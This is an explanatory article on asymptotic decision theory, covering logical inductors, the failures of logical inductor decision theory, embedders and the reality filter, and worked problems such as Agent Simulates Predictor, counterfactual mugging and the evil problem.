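# Asymptotic decision theory: choosing actions by their long-run performance under logical uncertainty

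## Why an agent needs to learn what its other choices would have led to

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) is a proposal for how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about mathematical facts, including facts about its own behaviour. It dates from late 2016 and grew out of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A decision theory is a rule that takes a description of a situation and returns the best available action, usually by comparing what would happen under each option. ADT is meant for computer programs that know their own source code and whose surroundings may contain copies or predictions of them. Such programs have trouble even stating that comparison.

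The output of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact. If a program returns "left" on a given input, asking what would have happened if it had returned "right" means asking what follows from a false mathematical statement, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. People can still answer such questions. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of a mathematician who is asked "what if Fermat's last theorem were false?" and replies that there would then be non-modular elliptic curves. That answer is reasonable and "then 1 equals 2" is not, although both follow in classical logic.

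A logical counterfactual is an answer to the question "what would have happened if this algorithm had output something else?" Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, presented logical counterfactuals as one of two recent insights that could advance decision theory. They tried to make the idea precise in a companion paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, once with graphical models and once with proof search.

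### Two small problems

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that wants money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it uses evidential decision theory (EDT), it compares the options by conditional expectation, which is how much money it expects to have given that it takes a particular bill. Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the $5 bill. To calculate the probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 bill, it must divide by the probability of taking the $10 bill, which is zero. The value it calculates for that option is therefore meaningless. If that value happens to be below $5, the agent takes the $5 bill, just as it was certain it would.

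*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) notes that this trap is extremely unstable. Once the agent gives any positive probability to taking the 10, its conditional estimates in this problem are perfect.

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, since agents who do so tend to find the million. Causal decision theory, which counts only what the act causes, recommends taking both, since the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. When the predictor works by analysing the agent's program, the dispute becomes one about logical counterfactuals,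 namely whether the prediction would also be different if the program's output were different.

### Logical inductors

An agent in such a position needs probabilities for mathematical statements, and ordinary probability theory does not supply them. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that mathematics already settles but that take too much computation to work out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Unlike uncertainty about an unseen coin toss, it could be resolved by more computing time, without any new observation. The laws of probability rule it out, because they require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1+1=2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2.

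Standard theories of rational choice have the same requirement. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that these theories assume logical omniscience, which leads to contradictions when the environment can contain a description of the agent. This is common in games, because the other players are predicting the agent.

The logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them turn by turn. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half.

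One is the deductive process, which slowly produces theorems. For example, by turn t it might have produced every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most t characters. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, compares the process to a community of mathematicians and programmers. A reasoner waits for their proofs and meanwhile guesses which claims will turn out true.

The other ingredient is a set of traders. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares that a computer can generate in polynomial time, which roughly means efficiently. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some bound while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, a trader can exploit a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever by buying one share a day, paying 50 cents for each and collecting a dollar for each once the theorem has appeared. A logical inductor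 is a market that no efficient trader can exploit, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable one exists for every deductive process.

Under that condition, the prices must eventually reflect any efficiently recognisable pattern, because some trader could profit from a pattern they missed. For example, if a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run on later inputs, the inductor comes to give high probability to "its output on input t is 0, 1 or 2" by turn t, long before anyone could finish the run. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor's probability that a given late digit is a 7 settles at about 10%.

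Decisions call for expected values as well as probabilities. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the inductor's expectation on turn t is

𝔼_t(X) = (1/t) · [ℙ_t(X > 0) + ℙ_t(X > 1/t) + … + ℙ_t(X > (t−1)/t)],

where ℙ_t is the price on turn t. The formula adds up the prices of ever higher thresholds. On turn 10, a market certain that X is 0.65 gives full price to the seven thresholds from 0 to 0.6 and nothing to the rest, and so returns 0.7. The grid becomes finer by one step each turn.

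Two sequences of expectations are equal in the limit when the gap between 𝔼_t(X_t) and 𝔼_t(Y_t) shrinks to zero as t grows. Nearly every argument about ADT relies on this relation, which is weaker than equality. It holds, for instance, when X_t and Y_t are provably equal on every turn and an efficient program can write both down. If a gap of some fixed size kept returning, a trader could profit each time by buying the cheaper quantity and selling the more expensive one.

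Guarantees of this sort don't specify when good behaviour will begin. The condition rules out only unlimited profits, so it allows any finite number of blunders. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can ruin all of a logical inductor's beliefs on day 23 and still have a logical inductor. They also concede that their bounds on how quickly the good behaviour arrives are poor. A decision theory built on a logical inductor has the same limitation, which is why it is called "asymptotic". It may guarantee good average performance in the long run, but not good performance on any particular turn, such as turn 1,000.

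### LIDT and forced exploration

The obvious way to turn an inductor into an agent is logical inductor decision theory (LIDT). On each turn t, the agent takes an action A_t and receives utility U_t. To choose, it looks up the conditional expectation 𝔼_t(U_t | A_t = a) for each action a and takes the action with the highest value.

LIDT can fail forever in the 5-and-10 problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) constructs a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the wealth. The trader spends it all on conditional contracts, which are bets that become void if their condition turns out false. Its contracts on taking the 5 set that action's expected utility correctly, and its contracts on taking the 10 push that action's expected utility even lower. The agent therefore takes the 5. The trader loses nothing on the accurate contracts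 and the inaccurate ones are void, so it can do the same on the next turn with its fortune intact. No other trader has enough money to move the price. Garrabrant's first obstacle is that the agent can't observe untaken actions, so it never gets evidence against a false belief about them.

One commenter under Garrabrant's post concedes that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers turn to worst cases such as this contrived trader. Another notes that a modest change would fix this example: require prices to respect propositional logic and give probability 1 to whatever has already been proved. On that view, the two bills are only an illustration, and the change does not help in the cases that matter, where the agent cannot prove what each action would yield and has to generalise from experience. A third commenter proposed adding traders who keep the probability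 of every action above some minimum. That fails too, because a bet conditional on taking the 10 can lose money only if the agent takes the 10, so the agent has to do so now and then.

LIDT therefore makes the agent ignore its estimates with a small probability ε and choose an action pseudorandomly, in a way the inductor cannot predict. The bets on the 10 are then sometimes settled, the rich trader loses its money, and the agent converges to taking the 10 on all but about a fraction ε of turns.

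An agent that explores and makes many decisions will eventually explore its way into a disaster. Garrabrant considers it a bigger problem that the agent can now take the same action for two reasons, either because it looked best or because the exploration clause required it. Other parties may be able to predict the action in one kind of case but not the other.

Suppose the agent receives, besides the bill it takes, a bonus of $100 times p, the probability the market assigns to its taking the 5. This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor exactly as well informed as the agent. The market cannot predict when the agent will explore, so p is the same whichever bill the agent explores. An exploratory 5 earns 5 + 100p dollars and an exploratory 10 earns 10 + 100p, so the 10 always looks $5 better. The agent learns to take the 10, p falls to almost nothing, and earnings settle near $10 a turn. A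 program that always took the 5 would earn about $105 a turn.

LIDT fails in the same way in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the opponent is about as powerful as the LIDT agent and tries to imitate it, and both begin by cooperating. The agent's random defections are uncorrelated with the opponent's forecast, so the agent does better when it defects. It learns to defect more, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up defecting. LIDT also fails Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is weaker than the agent.

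In all these cases, exploration gives the agent accurate data about what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, but its decision depends on what would happen if it were the kind of agent that takes that action.

### Facts an agent cannot unlearn

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even when the predictor is far stronger than the agent and foresees every exploration step. Each turn, the agent knows a random bit b that is hidden from the predictor, and again picks a bill. If b is 1, the agent also receives a large reward, provided the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the 5 had b been 0.

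The best policy is to take the $10 when b is 1 and the $5 when b is 0. If the reward is $100 and b is equally likely to be 0 or 1, this policy averages $57.50 a turn, compared with $10 for always taking the $10. LIDT still converges to always taking the $10. When b is 1, nothing the agent does now can change what it would have done if b had been 0. When b is 0, the reward isn't available, so taking the $5 seems only to lose $5.

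Garrabrant defends this odd set-up by arguing that its structure is common. A person with no secret may still decline to answer certain questions, even though refusing has social downsides, so that declining gives nothing away when they do have a secret. Poker players face the same problem constantly. An LIDT agent in this set-up would also choose to change its own decision theory, which is a bad sign for any theory of rational choice. Before it learns b, the agent can see that it will take the 10 whatever b is, and it would rather commit to taking the 5 if b is 0.

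Under ordinary uncertainty, the known remedy is updateless decision theory. The agent goes back to the probabilities it held before it learned b and picks a whole policy, a function from observations to actions. A logical inductor's beliefs do not come from conditioning a fixed prior on evidence, so it has no prior to go back to once a computation has finished. This obstacle is called "no updatelessness for computations". ADT's contribution concerns the first obstacle, and it does not remove this one. Alex Appel (2018), in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, reports that ADT does not pay up in counterfactual mugging, the standard problem of this type.

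### The origin of ADT

ADT is slightly older than Garrabrant's post. In the discussion under Appel's rewrite, a commenter who says they helped invent ADT dates LIDT to early 2016, very shortly after logical inductors, and ADT to late 2016. Appel had remembered ADT as coming first, because the ADT paper seemed to have reached the Agent Foundations Forum, where MIRI's researchers posted work in progress, before any write-up of LIDT did. MIRI's review of its work in 2016 is consistent with the commenter's dates. MIRI began applying logical inductors to decision problems that year and ended it with a backlog of results to write up.

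The new proposal dropped both conditioning on the agent's own action and forced exploration. It treats a decision problem as a function, called an embedder, that takes any strategy and returns its utility. Abram Demski's *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* separates ADT into two algorithms, SADT and DDT. SADT receives an embedder and imitates whichever available strategy has the highest expected utility when plugged in. DDT chooses which embedder to give SADT. It discards those that fail a test against reality and picks the one with the highest expected utility from the rest.

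## Choosing a strategy when the decision problem is given as a function

SADT is given an embedder, so it only has to work out which strategy to imitate, not which embedder is right. ADT has had its main success on this easier task, but its original optimality theorem for the task turned out to be false.

### Embedders and the argmax agent

Appel defines a strategy a as a program that reads the inductor's prices on turn t and outputs an action a_t. An embedder E is a sequence of functions, one for each turn, where E_t maps an action to a utility between 0 and 1. E_t may use random bits, for example if the environment contains dice, as long as a computer can approximate the probabilities of its possible outputs.

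The argmax agent for E, written am_E, has a finite list of strategies. On turn t it asks the inductor for

𝔼_t(E_t(a_t))

for each strategy a on the list, and it outputs the action of the strategy with the highest value. ("Argmax" is the mathematical name for the input at which a function is highest.) The strategies have to be computable, because the agent must be able to run whichever one wins. The embedder may be far too slow to run in time, but the inductor can still estimate its output.

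The argmax agent compares a function's outputs on several inputs instead of conditioning on its own action, as LIDT does. Those outputs are well defined whatever the agent goes on to do.

In the 5-and-10 problem, for example, the embedder is a short program that returns 5 for the $5 bill and 10 for the $10 bill, scaled to between 0 and 1. A trader who bets that the program returns less than 5 for the $10 bill loses the bet once the deductive process works out the answer, even if the agent has never taken that bill. Traders with false beliefs about untaken actions therefore lose money, so the agent doesn't need forced exploration to correct those beliefs.

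### Agent Simulates Predictor

Newcomb's problem becomes harder when the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Gary Drescher posed this version, Agent Simulates Predictor, as a challenge to updateless decision theory. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides, while the agent can simulate the predictor in full and so learn what is in the opaque box. That knowledge stays the same whichever action the agent considers, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this reasoning and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent's extra computing power costs it a million dollars.

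In Appel's version, action 1 means taking only the opaque box and action 2 means taking both. Both actions pay $1,000,000 times p, where p is the probability the inductor assigns to the agent taking action 1. Action 2 pays an additional $1,000.

An LIDT agent gradually shifts towards action 2 because exploration never changes p. It shifted towards the $10 bill for the same reason when the market's prediction paid a bonus. At p = 0.5, an exploratory action 1 earns $500,000 and an exploratory action 2 earns $501,000. Action 2 still earns $1,000 more as p falls, so the agent ends up earning little more than $1,000 a turn.

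Suppose an argmax agent now has two strategies, "always 1" and "always 2", and an embedder that puts the chosen strategy in both places where the agent appears in the problem, the action and the prediction. With "always 1", the predictor predicts action 1 with certainty, so the embedder returns $1,000,000. With "always 2", it predicts action 2 with certainty, and the embedder returns $1,000. The agent therefore copies "always 1". The inductor learns that the agent does this on every turn, so p approaches 1 and the agent actually earns close to $1,000,000.

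Adding strategies that randomise would not change the result. One that takes action 1 with probability q earns 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q) dollars on average, which is highest at q = 1. But the best strategy depends on how the predictor pays out. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) also considers a predictor that fills the box whenever its confidence in action 1 reaches a cutoff such as 95%. Against that predictor, the best strategy takes action 1 with a probability just above the cutoff and collects the extra $1,000 on the remaining turns.

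This result depends heavily on the embedder. If the embedder substituted the strategy only for the action and left the prediction tied to the real agent, it would return $1,000,000 × p for "always 1" and $1,000 more for "always 2". The argmax agent would then end up with $1,000 a turn, just as LIDT does. An argmax agent cannot tell which of the two embedders is right.

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* considers whether SADT's success on Agent Simulates Predictor depends on a kind of mistake. SADT assumes that it can get whatever another agent gets by copying that agent's strategy. A more realistic reasoner would notice that taking both boxes brings in more money on this turn, and would end up poorer for it. If the success did depend on this mistake, any repair that made ADT more realistic would also make it fail on Agent Simulates Predictor. Demski doubts that it does and blames the choice of embedder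 instead, since SADT only uses the counterfactuals it receives.

Appel is about 90% confident that the same feature lets ADT win two related problems. One is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and offers a lift only if he predicts that the passenger will pay on reaching town. Once in town, the passenger gains nothing by paying. But ADT plugs each strategy into the whole problem, where "pay" leads to a rescue and "refuse" leads to being left in the desert.

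In XOR blackmail, a good predictor sends the agent a letter demanding money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has occurred, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. An agent that conditions on its own action sees that, given the letter, paying means there was no disaster, so it pays. But its strategy has no effect on how often disasters happen. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance and costs $1,000,000, and the letter demands $1,000. Refusing loses an average of $10,000 a turn. Paying loses the same $10,000 plus the $1,000 demanded on the 99% of turns without a disaster, for an average total of $10,990. An embedder that plugs in whole strategies shows this difference directly.

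### Counterfactual mugging and Average DT

Plugging in strategies does not help when the inductor is already confident of the logical fact that the problem depends on. In counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, a predictor looks at a digit of π. If the digit is even, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. If half the digits are even, an agent that always pays when asked averages $4,950 per digit, while one that always refuses averages $0.

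ADT refuses to pay. It compares strategies by their expected utility on the current turn, and by the time the predictor asks for money, the inductor has learned that the digit is even. The embedder cannot make the digit odd, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

Average DT, which Demski proposed in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), is a variant that does pay. It scores each strategy by its average utility over all the problems so far instead of its expected utility on the present one. It needs a sequence of decision problems, a finite list of strategies, a small margin ε, and a trusted method for working out what utility the agent would have received had it acted differently. To find out whether solving logical counterfactuals would also solve updatelessness, Demski assumes that such a method exists.

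On problem n, the agent calculates, for each strategy, the average utility it would have received by following that strategy on every problem up to n. It switches to the strategy with the highest average only if that average exceeds its current strategy's by more than ε. This margin stops it from switching forever between nearly equal strategies.

Demski proves that this works under two conditions. The average for each strategy must converge, and the problems must be "tail-dependent", which means that two strategies that agree from some point onwards have the same long-run average, so early mistakes don't affect it. Once every average is close enough to its limit, the agent never switches again, and its own long-run average is within ε of the best on the list. If a single early decision permanently affects performance, the guarantee fails, and the agent ignores the lasting damage.

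In counterfactual mugging over consecutive digits of π, paying averages about $4,950 and refusing averages $0, so Average DT pays even when it knows that the current digit is even. A commenter on the post described the averaging as a way of introducing artificial logical uncertainty. Demski replied that the agent acts as though it did not know which problem in the sequence it was facing.

The weakness is that someone has to choose the sequence. If it contains only the even digits, paying loses $100 every time, so Average DT refuses, even though the agent's actual situation, including the predictor and the digit, has not changed. Demski compares the sequence to the prior in updateless decision theory, because it determines which possibilities the agent prepares for. He suggests choosing the broader sequence when there is no reason to do otherwise. This is a rule of thumb, and Demski did not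 expect to find a universal sequence that would make it unnecessary.

Later in 2017 Demski found a method that needs no such averaging. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, an agent facing problem n first runs its inductor only to an earlier stage f(n) and uses the prices at that stage to choose a policy. The policy can use the inductor's later, better prices. If the digit is still unknown at stage f(n), paying looks like a good policy, so the agent commits to it. The arbitrary element is now f. If f grows too fast, the digit is already known when the agent chooses a policy, but if f grows slowly, the agent takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it offers no principled way to pick f, but rates it above Average DT. A commenter under Appel's post later made much the same suggestion for ADT, with the same reservation.

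### The 2016 optimality theorem

The original ADT paper included a theorem that the argmax agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list. Appel states the standard in terms of dominance. Agent a dominates agent b on embedder E if

limsup_{t→∞} (1/t) · Σ_{i=1}^{t} (E_i(b_i) − E_i(a_i)) ≤ 0.

The sum is the total amount by which a has fallen short of b. Dividing by t gives the average shortfall per turn, and "limsup" is the highest level that average keeps returning to. Dominance therefore allows sublinear regret, meaning a loss that is finite or that grows forever but more slowly than the number of turns.

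The theorem required every strategy on the list to converge to a single probability distribution over actions, and every embedder to converge to a single payoff when given such a strategy. Embedders also had to be continuous, so that strategies with nearly the same actions received nearly the same utility. The agent had to use a softened argmax, which returns a mixture of the best strategies instead of copying one of them.

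These conditions exclude most games. Appel points out that they exclude even predicting a sequence of bits, where a good strategy has to keep changing its answer. A commenter under Demski's post on Average DT noted that they also exclude counterfactual mugging when the agent knows the digit, because the expected utility of an agent that pays whenever asked keeps going up and down with the digits, even though the agent always does the same thing.

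Even within this narrow class, the theorem is false. Its proof puts two strategies in the same group if their expected utilities become equal in the limit. Let A be the first strategy in the top group. All the lower groups eventually fall behind by more than a small margin, so the softened argmax ends up mixing only strategies from the top group. The proof then concludes that the agent's behaviour converges to A's. This does not follow, because strategies with the same expected utility in the limit may act quite differently, and a mixture of them need not resemble any of them.

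Appel gives a simple game in which this matters. The agent scores 1 if it makes the same move as its opponent and 0 otherwise, and the opponent always uses the same probabilities as the agent but draws its move independently. There are two moves, and the agent's list has one strategy for each, which always makes that move. Either strategy earns 1 because the opponent always matches it, so the softened argmax gives each a probability of one half. An agent that makes one of the moves with probability x matches its opponent with probability x² + (1 − x)², which is 0.5 at x = ½. The agent therefore earns half a point less than either strategy would on every turn. The game meets the theorem's conditions, since the strategies never change and the payoff varies smoothly with x.

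An ordinary argmax avoids this problem because it copies one strategy at a time, so the embedder puts the same definite move in both places and returns 1. Appel's rewrite uses an ordinary argmax but fails for a different reason.

### The evil problem

No decision theory can do best on every problem, since someone could always set up a problem that punishes agents for using it. Optimality theorems are therefore limited to "fair" problems. The 2016 paper defined a problem as fair if all agents that choose the same action get the same result, however they arrived at the choice.

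The "evil problem", which Appel credits to the writer drnickbone, passes that test and still singles out one theory. The agent may take one of two boxes. A predictor works out which box a user of some particular decision theory would take, and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, and the agent values its looks at $10. A user of the targeted theory can't get the $1,000 and may as well take the shiny box. Agents using other theories can work this out, take the plain box, and get $1,000. Any two agents that take the same box get the same payoff, so the problem counts as fair.

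Suppose the embedder contains a predictor that runs the argmax agent and puts the $1,000 in the box the agent does not take. The strategies are "take the plain box" and "take the shiny box". If the inductor predicts that the agent will take the plain box, then the $1,000 is probably in the shiny one, so the embedder gives the shiny box a higher value and the agent switches. If the inductor predicts the shiny box, the reverse happens. The agent settles into a pattern that the inductor cannot predict, and the two strategies have almost equal expected utility.

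The long-run frequencies follow from that equality. Let q be the share of turns on which the agent takes the shiny box. The plain box holds the money on a share q of turns, so it is worth 1,000q dollars on average, and the shiny box is worth 10 + 1,000(1 − q) dollars. These are equal when q = 0.505, so the agent takes the shiny box on 50.5% of turns, and each constant strategy earns $505 a turn. The agent never finds any money and earns only the $10 for the shiny box on 50.5% of turns, an average of $5.05 a turn. Appel prints 50.25%, $502.50 and $5.025, but at 50.25% a $10 shiny box would be worth $507.50 on average, which is more than the plain box's $502.50. The correction does not affect the argument. The agent earns almost $500 a turn less than "take the plain box", so it does not dominate the strategies on its list.

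On every turn, the box this agent left behind was the better one, and the agent can confirm this afterwards by running the embedder, so it has no false beliefs to correct. Appel concludes that the problem affects every decision theory that treats the environment as a function and plugs actions into it.

A commenter under Appel's post objected that nobody could construct the evil problem against the 2016 version of ADT. The 2016 theorem describes the agent's behaviour in the limit as a small parameter in its definition shrinks to zero. That limit may not be computable, and an embedder can't contain a predictor that runs an uncomputable agent. Appel agreed that the evil problem does not work against the original paper, but said this was because the paper lets agents output probability distributions over moves. Appel disliked this because it assumes an agent can randomise perfectly. In the rewrite,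 an agent that wants to randomise has to use a random-number generator in its environment, which may be correlated with other things, such as an opponent's choice.

The commenter had also said they didn't understand which step of the 2016 proof Appel thought was wrong. In the same reply, Appel pointed to the step from equal utility to equal behaviour and gave the matching game as a counterexample. The commenter then accepted that the proof contained an error, but maintained that some similar result might still hold and that taking the limit blocks the evil problem even without randomisation. The matching game refutes the 2016 theorem, while the evil problem shows that the same claim is false for Appel's simpler argmax agent.

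### Regret-free embedders

If the evil problem counts as fair, the definition of fairness needs to change. Appel proposed a replacement while trying to prove a new theorem. An embedder E is "regret-free" if, for every embedder F,

liminf_{t→∞} [𝔼_t(E_t(am_E,t)) − 𝔼_t(E_t(am_F,t))] ≥ 0,

where am_E,t is the action of am_E on turn t. Both terms measure utility in E. One is what the agent earns there by optimising for E, and the other is what it would earn there by optimising for F. In a regret-free embedder, the agent can never gain in the long run by being wrong about which problem it faces.

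The evil problem fails this test. Let F be a world that rewards taking the plain box. An agent that optimises for F takes the plain box on every turn, which earns $505 in the evil problem, compared with $5.05 for the argmax agent. The argmax agent would do better if it wrongly believed it was in F, because its choices would then differ from the ones the predictor is punishing.

A modified version passes. Its embedder substitutes the plugged-in action for both the prediction and the choice, so the predictor works against whoever is actually choosing. Every agent then gets either $0 or $10, and the argmax agent gets $10 by taking the shiny box. Appel considers this the proper way to judge a decision theory against a hostile predictor, because the predictor is then equally hostile to all theories.

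In a regret-free embedder, the argmax agent also does at least as well as each strategy on its list, as judged by the inductor's estimates. This is because, for any strategy, one can take F to be a world that rewards exactly what that strategy does, so that am_F copies it. The 2016 theorem was meant to establish this result, but here it follows almost directly from the definition, since calling an embedder regret-free comes close to assuming that the argmax agent is optimal there. The definition also leaves open how to recognise such an embedder in practice.

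Appel also found the definition inadequate because it protects only the argmax agent. An environment that systematically punishes some other decision theory may still count as regret-free because argmax agents do well in it. The natural remedy is to define regret relative to whichever agent is under consideration, but then ordinary problems can count as unfair to very simple agents. For instance, a program that always takes the $5 bill would do better in the 5-and-10 problem if it acted differently, so the problem would count as unfair to that program.

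## Learning which function describes the real situation

In Agent Simulates Predictor, an argmax agent earns a million dollars a turn with one embedder and a thousand with another. A real agent isn't told which embedder is right, so ADT's second part, DDT, has to choose one from a list.

### The full algorithm

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives the agent four inputs: a finite list of embedders, a finite list of strategies, a sequence of tolerances δ_t that shrinks to zero, and a logical inductor with "fast feedback" on the true utility U_t. Fast feedback means that an interval containing U_t appears in the deductive process on turn t + 1. Appel uses an interval because the exact value might have so many digits that traders would find it hard to judge their bets.

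On each turn the agent calculates a reality filter for every embedder E:

R_t(E) = max(0, 1 − |𝔼_t(E_t(ADT_t)) − 𝔼_t(U_t)| / δ_t).

Here ADT_t is the agent's own action on turn t. The program can refer to this action because it contains a description of its own source code, and the inductor can estimate the result before the agent decides. The filter is 1 if the embedder and reality give the agent exactly the same payoff. It falls steadily as the difference between the two payoffs grows, and reaches 0 when the difference equals the tolerance.

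The agent then finds the embedder with the highest value of

R_t(E) · 𝔼_t(E_t(am_E,t))

and takes the action that this embedder's argmax agent takes. The second factor is the utility that an agent optimising for E would get in E. This is the optimistic choice: among the embedders that pass the filter, the agent acts on the one that offers the most.

This example of one turn uses invented numbers. The agent can press a left button, which gives a real utility of 0.6, or a right button, which gives 0.3. Its strategies are "always left" and "always right", and the tolerance is 0.1. The inductor assigns 95% probability to the agent pressing left. Its estimate of the real utility is 0.60, slightly above the 0.585 that this probability implies.

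| Embedder | Left pays | Right pays | Expected for the agent itself | Filter | Best payoff on offer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.585 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Hopeful | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.610 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Jackpot | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.905 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Jackpot gives the highest value, but it overstates what the agent gets for its usual behaviour, so it fails the filter. Hopeful is wrong only about a button that the agent hardly ever presses, so it passes, and the agent presses right and gets 0.3. If the agent kept pressing right, the inductor's estimate would approach 0.3, while Hopeful gives 0.8. That gap is far larger than the tolerance, so Hopeful would fail and the agent would go back to the left button.

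### Whether the right embedder passes

The filter is useful only if it keeps the accurate embedder, which Appel's Theorem 1 addresses. If the real utility on every turn comes from running E_t on the agent's action with fresh random bits, then the gap between 𝔼_t(E_t(ADT_t)) and 𝔼_t(U_t) shrinks to zero.

The proof describes a trader who would profit if the gap kept coming back. Suppose the embedder's value is 0 or 1, depending on a fair coin toss, and the market keeps pricing E_t(ADT_t) at 0.6 and U_t at 0.5. The trader sells the first and buys the second, collecting 0.1 for each pair of shares. A single pair could still lose money because of the coin, so the trader deals in small fractions of a share over many turns until they add up to one whole share, and then starts a new batch. By the law of large numbers, from some point on the gain or loss due to chance in each batch is less than half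 the price gap, so every later batch makes a profit. The trader would then exploit the market, which cannot happen with a logical inductor.

Theorem 1 doesn't specify how fast the gap shrinks. The tolerance also shrinks, and if it shrinks faster than the gap, even the accurate embedder fails. Appel's rewrite assumes that the accurate embedder's filter tends to 1. In a follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), Appel concedes that this is very hard to guarantee for any particular rate.

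The theorem also doesn't guarantee that wrong embedders fail. For example, one of the two embedders for Agent Simulates Predictor substitutes the strategy into the prediction, and the other doesn't. When the strategy is the agent itself, both give the utility that the agent can really expect, so both pass on every turn.

Optimism then determines which embedder the agent uses. The embedder that substitutes in both places gives a value of $1,000,000. The other gives $1,000,000 × p plus $1,000, where p is the probability the inductor assigns to the agent taking only the opaque box. The second value is higher only when p is above 0.999, and the agent then takes both boxes, which lowers p. When p is below 0.999, the agent takes one box, which raises p. As a result, it takes one box on about 99.9% of turns and earns about $999,000 a turn. That is close to the best result, but the filter never distinguishes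 the two embedders. Appel says only that ADT will converge to taking one box if it learns to use the embedder that substitutes in both places.

### Optimism in place of exploration

Appel argues that ADT needs no exploration steps because it can correct both overestimates and underestimates. If the expected utility under an embedder is too high, the agent acts on that embedder, gets less than expected, and the embedder becomes less likely to pass the filter. If the inductor's estimate is too low, traders can profit by correcting the price even if the agent never acts on that embedder, as they do in the 5-and-10 problem.

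In the example with the two buttons, the first kind of correction is never quite complete. Once the agent predictably presses left, Hopeful is again accurate about everything the agent does, so it passes the filter and its score returns to 0.8. Let q be the probability that the agent presses right, and δ the tolerance. Hopeful's error is 0.5q and its score is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5q/δ), while the accurate embedder scores 0.6. The scores are equal when q = δ/2. If the tolerance stayed at 0.1, the agent would keep pressing the worse button on about 5% of turns, and at 0.01 on about 0.5%. The average loss shrinks to zero as the tolerance does.

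This agent behaves much like one that explores less and less often, although its program has no exploration clause. That may help to reconcile Appel's description with that of Demski, who calls ADT "an epsilon-exploration approach" in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*. Demski was writing in 2017 about the original 2016 version, whose definition includes a small parameter ε, but doesn't explain how the exploration comes about. Appel doesn't discuss whether that version explored. It is therefore safe to say that the 2018 algorithm needs no exploration steps, but unclear whether the 2016 one does.

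### The button that always promises to improve

The list of embedders has to be finite, which Appel considers the algorithm's most prominent flaw. Suppose an agent can press a button, and its list contains infinitely many embedders. In the first, the button gives 1 unit of utility on every press. In the second, it gives an electric shock on the first press and 1 unit of utility on every later press. In others, the first two presses give shocks, or the first three, and so on, and in one, every press gives a shock.

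If the button gives shocks forever, the agent keeps pressing it. After 100 shocks, the agent has evidence against every embedder that predicted fewer than 100. But the embedder that predicted exactly 100 has been right every time, and it assigns a value of 1 to the next press. After the 101st shock, the embedder that predicted exactly 101 takes its place. If the list of embedders were finite, the agent would eventually run out of such embedders.

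A commenter under Appel's post suggested borrowing from algorithms for infinite bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among endlessly many slot machines with unknown payouts. The agent would subtract a complexity penalty from each embedder's score. Suppose leaving the button alone yields 0.5, and the penalty is 0.05 for each binary digit of the number of shocks an embedder predicts. Any number from 1,024 up has at least eleven binary digits, so the penalty is at least 0.55 and the agent leaves the button alone. But the agent would also give up on a button that really did start yielding rewards after 2,000 shocks. The commenter did not develop the idea or prove anything about it.

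Appel also points out that ADT optimises each choice separately and does not naturally handle sequences of choices. Suppose a button gives one shock and then a reward of 1 forever. The accurate embedder's output for the first press is just the shock, so the agent would refuse to press the button even though it had the right embedder.

### Three models of a game of chicken

In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. A driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, somewhat worse by swerving, and worst by crashing. Suppose both drivers run the same ADT program. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* considers three embedders, each of which puts the strategy being tested in the place of player 1.

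| Embedder | Player 2 | Result if player 1 always goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The same strategy as player 1 | They crash |
| Spoofer | An ADT agent that thinks it is playing against player 1's strategy | Player 2 learns to swerve |
| Delusion | An ADT agent that thinks it is playing against an ADT agent, whoever player 1 is | Depends on what ADT does against itself |

Demski did not choose the name "Delusion" for this embedder and would have called it the real embedder, but kept the name because it is debatable which embedder better represents the real game.

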